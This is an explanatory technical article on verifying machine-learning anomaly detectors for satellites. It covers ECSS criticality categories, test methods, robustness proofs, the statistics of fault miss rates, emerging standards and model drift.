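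Whether the handbook covers a detector depends on what the rest of the design relies on the detector to do. Suppose a cargo spacecraft is docking with a crewed station, and a thruster that sticks open could drive it into the station. If nothing compensates for such a failure, the spacecraft's control software is category A. Adding an independent monitor that notices the stuck thruster and stops the approach would lower the control software to category B, but the monitor itself would then be category A. If that monitor is a learned detector, the strictest requirements apply to the component that is hardest to verify.

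The project could instead fly the same detector as an extra source of warnings and keep a conventional monitor as the compensating provision. If the detector then failed, the project would lose only an early warning. The table gives the likely category for a detector in different roles.

| Role of the detector | Likely category | Covered by the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| Advises operators while all existing checks stay in place | D or C | Yes |
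| Can switch off a reaction wheel, but limit checks and safe mode can still save the mission | C | Yes |
| Replaces the only protection against losing the mission | B | Yes |
| Compensates for a failure that could be catastrophic | A | No |

In the second row, the limit checks and safe mode are category B software because they compensate for a critical failure. Removing them to save effort would raise the detector from category C to B.

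The boundary between A and B is less clear for a satellite with no crew nearby. ECSS lists "loss of mission" as critical in its dependability rules but "loss of system" as catastrophic in its safety rules. A detector that is the only protection against a dead battery could arguably fall under either, so the project and its customer need to agree on which applies before they choose a design.

The handbook advises against compensating for one learned model with another, so two learned detectors monitoring the same wheel would not lower each other's category. For category B, the handbook suggests that the model and its safety cage share as little hardware as possible, including power and memory.

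### What data and tests can show

ESA's PASSIONS study calls for evidence about the data, the trained model and the model as implemented. Evidence about the data starts with the operational design domain, a list of the conditions in which the detector must work. For a detector of wheel faults, these might be five operating modes, sunlight or shadow, four seasons, and either all wheels running or one switched off. That makes 5 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 80 combinations. If no wheel has ever been switched off, the telemetry contains no examples of 40 of them, however many years it covers.

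Counting the combinations of operating conditions in the training data shows which are missing, and engineers can then keep the detector switched off in those conditions. The count does not show how the detector would react to a fault. ECSS also recommends testing important conditions separately, because a detector can perform well on average but poorly in eclipse or during manoeuvres.

Gasperski and colleagues covered conditions more systematically with combinatorial testing, which generates enough cases to include every combination of values for any *t* inputs. In conventional software, combinations of up to six inputs reveal about 99 percent of defects. Their telemetry models passed all 21 tests for single inputs, but only 95.6 percent of 441 tests for pairs and 96.6 percent of 3,970 tests for groups of four. The published percentages imply that no more than about 14 of the 3,970 cases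 were healthy, so the results provide a lot of evidence about missed anomalies in the tested conditions but almost none about false alarms.

A second method, metamorphic testing, checks whether a model's output changes as expected when the input changes. For example, a model that correctly recognises a healthy event should still do so after the recording is shifted by one second. Engineers do not need to label the altered recording. Gasperski and colleagues wrote 15 such rules and published results for five. On each of the five, their best models failed 30 of 150 tests. The counts might be identical because one model failed every time while others passed, but the slides do not give results for each model. A failure can also mean that the engineer's expectation was wrong, since a one-second shift might matter for a fast-moving robot arm.

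Code coverage, a standard measure of test thoroughness, is the share of a program's code that the tests execute. It can be misleading for neural networks because a simple network performs the same multiplications for every input, so a single window of telemetry can execute nearly all its code. Neuron coverage instead measures how many of the network's units become active during the tests. ECSS describes it as a stand-in for the effectiveness of the test data, but high neuron coverage does not mean that the detector's answers are right.

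#### Injected faults

Engineers can use fault injection to measure the smallest fault a detector finds. For example, they might raise a wheel's motor current in steps of 0.01 amperes and record how often the detector flags each step. Faults in real equipment, like those in *Lightweight Open Source On-Spacecraft Machine Learning With mlpack and F Prime*, are better evidence than altered data because their effects spread through the hardware.

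The ECSS handbook recommends using augmented data, which developers make by altering real data, for training and validation but never for the final test. Adding an offset to healthy telemetry is a form of augmentation, so the advice, taken literally, rules out the synthetic faults that Capelli and colleagues and the Hera team used to calculate their detection rates. Developers who have no real faults can hardly avoid testing on synthetic ones, but they should report those results separately from results on real anomalies.

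#### Tests on the flight computer

ECSS advises engineers to repeat the whole evaluation after pruning or quantising a model, first on the development computer and then on the target hardware. The second step matters because a model can lose accuracy on the target hardware, as Airbus's antenna model did when it moved to the accelerator. Tests on the target hardware can establish that the detector finishes on time and gives the same answers as the version tested on the ground, but a detector that matches that version will also miss any type of fault that version misses.

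ECSS's test methods also include flipping bits in the stored weights to measure the effect of radiation errors.

### Robustness bounds and formal proofs

A robustness bound gives the distance an input can move before the detector's decision changes. For a simple detector, engineers can calculate it by hand. In the wheel example, speed and current have a correlation of 0.95, so a measurement error of δ standard deviations changes the Mahalanobis distance by at most

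δ / √(1 − 0.95) = 4.5δ

The healthy reading had a distance of 1.5. With an alarm threshold of 3.7, no error smaller than (3.7 − 1.5)/4.5 = 0.49 standard deviations can cause a false alarm. That is about 0.05 amperes or 245 rpm.

This guarantee also means that the detector will miss a fault that raises the current by 0.04 amperes from the same reading. In general, proving that small disturbances do not affect an anomaly detector's output also proves that it misses small faults. Engineers need to decide how large a change should count as noise before they ask for more robustness.

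Neural networks need special software for such proofs. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, applied a tool called Marabou to part of a reaction-wheel fault classifier from Thales and Sweden's KTH Royal Institute of Technology. The classifier first estimates the wheel's friction f from its speed ω with the formula

f = f_d sign(ω) + f_v ω + noise

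where f_d is the dry friction between solid surfaces in the bearing and f_v measures the drag of the lubricant. Simple thresholds recognise two of the four fault types from the average friction. The other two change the dry friction in characteristic jumps, and two small neural networks recognise them from histograms of those jumps.

Marabou takes a range for each input and the class that the network should output. It either proves that the network outputs this class for every combination of inputs within those ranges or produces a counterexample. With larger or more complicated networks, it may do neither. These two networks each have one hidden layer of ten neurons, so Marabou always returns a proof or a counterexample.

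The proofs cover only the networks, not the steps that turn raw telemetry into histograms. Longuet and colleagues could not verify the complete algorithm because its designers had not built it for formal verification. Noise in the telemetry might change where the software detects a jump, and so move the histogram further than the proof covers. In ordinary tests, the classifier recognised 98.1 percent of healthy sequences. Robustness proofs would not correct the errors on the other 1.9 percent, because a network can be very stable and still classify a sequence wrongly.

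Network size also limits verification. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes an early success in verifying a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions, but notes that exact verification becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons. Exact verification requires full access to the weights, which a supplier may not want to share. ECSS considers verification difficult even for shallow networks and recommends combining proofs with tests on sampled inputs.

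Even with unlimited computing power, engineers would still have to write down what to prove. They can easily write a formula for "no alarm within these ranges", but not for "an alarm for every sticking bearing", because nobody has a complete description of the telemetry that sticking bearings can produce.

### Explanations and shadow operation

Explanations can show that a detector gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Peepholes, for example, revealed one autoencoder's bias towards the first wheel. *Satellite reaction wheels fault detection based on normalized conformal prediction intervals* (2026) models normal friction with symbolic regression, which searches for an explicit formula. This model is easier to inspect because engineers can compare the formula with the known physics of a bearing. But even a convincing explanation of one alarm doesn't show whether the detector misses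 other faults.

In shadow operation, the detector processes live telemetry but cannot act, and engineers compare its alarms with what happened. This is the best way to measure false alarms, because the satellite produces healthy telemetry all day. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, then after *T* years without one, engineers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 3/*T* a year. For three years, that limit is about one false alarm a year. An operator with 36 similar satellites could collect three years of telemetry in a month, but that month would not cover every season.

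Shadow operation reveals much less about missed faults, since a healthy satellite may have only a few faults in that time. Operators may also overlook some of the faults the detector misses, which then go uncounted.

### How many faults are enough?

Suppose a detector misses a share *m* of all faults. Its chance of catching *n* independent faults in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate still plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one for which this chance equals 5 percent:

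m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A detector that misses 28 percent of faults would still catch all nine faults in a test about one time in twenty, so a perfect score does not rule out a miss rate that high.

| Independent faults, all caught | Miss rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 9 | 28% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 157 | 1.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Showing a miss rate below 1 percent therefore requires detecting 299 faults without a miss. If the detector misses one, the number rises to 473. ESA's three-mission dataset contains only 157 anomalies, so even detecting all of them would not be enough.

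The best version of Telemanom run on a small set of channels found 25 of 29 anomalies on ESA's first mission. That is a miss rate of 14 percent, but with so few anomalies the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 29 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the faults are independent and resemble those the detector will meet later. Nine faults from only three causes may provide little more evidence than three independent faults, and a miss rate of 63 percent would then still be plausible. Anomalies from other satellites help only if those satellites have similar equipment and fail in similar ways.

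#### Why synthetic faults do not close the gap

Engineers can generate 299 synthetic faults in seconds. If the detector catches them all, it probably misses fewer than 1 percent of the faults that this generator produces. The miss rate for real faults is

m = c × mₛ + (1 − c) × mᵤ

where c is the share of real faults that resemble the synthetic ones, mₛ is the miss rate for those faults and mᵤ is the miss rate for the rest. Suppose c is 80 percent and mₛ is 1 percent. If the detector misses half of the unfamiliar faults, its overall miss rate is 10.8 percent. If it misses all of them, the rate is 20.8 percent.

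A million more synthetic faults would make the estimate of mₛ more precise but would leave c and mᵤ unknown. The antenna fault described earlier came from a design error that nobody had foreseen, so the generator would probably not have included it. Better simulators can raise c, but to estimate it, engineers need real faults for comparison, which they lack.

Before launch, a satellite project can gather good evidence about a detector's false alarms, computing time and detection of specified faults, but it cannot prove that the miss rate for faults in general is very low. This favours using the detector in addition to conventional protection, so that its benefit does not depend on that miss rate.

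### Standards in preparation

ECSS plans to turn some of the guidance in its existing handbook into requirements. A chart dated October 2025 lists a new standard, ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, *Machine learning software engineering, verification and validation*, as "in production or planned" (ECSS, 2025). ECSS does not appear to have released a draft for public review by early December 2026.

The handbook's history suggests that a standard may take a while. ECSS (2023) extended the public review of the draft to 6 October 2023, and the final version came out 13 months later. The draft was called a "machine learning qualification handbook", but the published title leaves out "qualification".

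ESA is also funding a project by KP Labs, Airbus Defence and Space and ESA's technology centre, ESTEC, to develop a verification plan and supporting software. The partners aim to try both on anomaly detection in telemetry, camera-based navigation and Earth observation. They hope the results will extend the handbook and lead towards an industry-wide standard.

The project started on 11 April 2025, and ESA lists two talks on telemetry in spring 2026, one about formal verification and conformal prediction and the other about small satellites. Combining formal verification with conformal prediction makes sense because a proof can cover every small change to a given input, while conformal prediction can control the false-alarm rate if new telemetry resembles the calibration data. However, neither method measures how often a detector misses unfamiliar faults.

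#### NASA

NASA's directive on software engineering, NPR 7150.2, also sorts software into lettered classes. Class A is for crewed space systems and class B for uncrewed ones, so the class depends more on mission type and less on compensating provisions than it does in Europe. According to Gasperski and colleagues, the directive, NASA's software safety standard (NASA-STD-8719.13) and the ECSS standards all fail to account for machine learning.

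A team at the Canadian company MDA Space uses an approach borrowed from self-driving cars. The team defines what the model should do and where it will operate, studies its behaviour under those conditions, and presents the evidence in a safety case. A safety case can combine kinds of evidence that are each incomplete, but the customer still has to judge whether the argument is strong enough.

#### Aviation

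Aviation has more detailed guidance, although it is also unfinished. *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025) draws on a concept paper that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in March 2024. The concept paper covers the lower two of the three levels of autonomy described earlier. By analogy, a detector that advises operators would fit this guidance, while one that switches off equipment on its own would probably fall outside it.

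The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly preparing an aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983. ECSS's handbook listed it as expected in 2023. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), it was still a draft in October 2026, with publication planned for 31 December. Satellite projects could adapt its methods, but they would not get an aviation authority's approval for the result.

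Aviation faces the same statistical problem on a larger scale. A typical safety target is less than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without such an event, or 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Aircraft designers therefore also rely on redundancy, analysis and a controlled development process, and satellite designers will have to do the same.

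### Drift and requalification

A detector can become less accurate after it has been accepted, even if its software doesn't change. ECSS distinguishes two causes. Data drift occurs when the inputs move away from the test data, for example because a new observation plan makes the wheels run faster. Behaviour drift occurs when the relation between the inputs and the correct answer changes. For example, an ageing bearing may need more current at the same speed, and operators may decide to accept this as normal.

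Engineers can look for drift by comparing new inputs with the training data and tracking missing values, invalid outputs and scores close to the alarm threshold. These measures have to fit within the satellite's storage and radio capacity, so designers should choose them early. The measures show that conditions have changed, but an engineer must still decide whether the satellite is ageing normally or developing a fault.

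The usual remedy is retraining, which replaces the model that the customer accepted. Hundman and colleagues retrained the models in NASA's pilot every three days. With a separate model for each of more than 700 channels, that makes about 85,000 new models a year, too many to formally review each one.

Frequent retraining also prevents engineers from collecting much evidence about any single model. If they replace a detector every month, then even after a month of shadow operation without false alarms, they can conclude only that it raises fewer than three a month. Three years of evidence would be spread across 36 models.

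It is more practical to qualify the retraining procedure. The project sets rules for selecting data, the tests that every new model must pass and the largest change it will accept without a review. ECSS already asks suppliers to plan for regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken existing functions, and for "delta qualification" of reused software. A project could divide the work as follows.

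| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| New threshold | Replay of healthy telemetry and recorded faults |
| New weights from recent telemetry | The same replay, checks on the training data, a comparison on the flight processor and a period in shadow operation |
| New input channels or network design | All of the above, plus the failure analysis and the safety cage tests |
| New task for the detector, such as switching off a wheel | A new criticality category and whatever evidence it requires |

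The replay should include every fault the old model caught, so that engineers notice if the new one misses any. But if they use the same faults to choose between dozens of versions, they will eventually tune the model to those faults. ECSS recommends using test data only once, to evaluate the final candidate. With so few real faults, a project might set a small group aside to test major changes and use the rest for routine updates.

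ECSS recommends retraining on the ground for most space systems. Training needs more computing power than most satellites have, and sending down enough data to check the result can take up much of the radio link's capacity. New models can then enter service gradually. An operator with several satellites might run the old and new versions side by side for a period, then activate the new detector on one satellite first.

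All of these checks can miss slow wear, because retraining can lead the model to classify it as normal. The new model will then raise fewer alarms than the old one and may look like an improvement. Testing it on recorded faults will not reveal the problem if those faults were all sudden.

ECSS advises operators to keep the original model. They can use it to catch the mistake by having it continue to score new telemetry without raising alarms. If the original model's score for one wheel keeps rising while the retrained model's stays flat, an engineer should inspect that wheel before approving another update.
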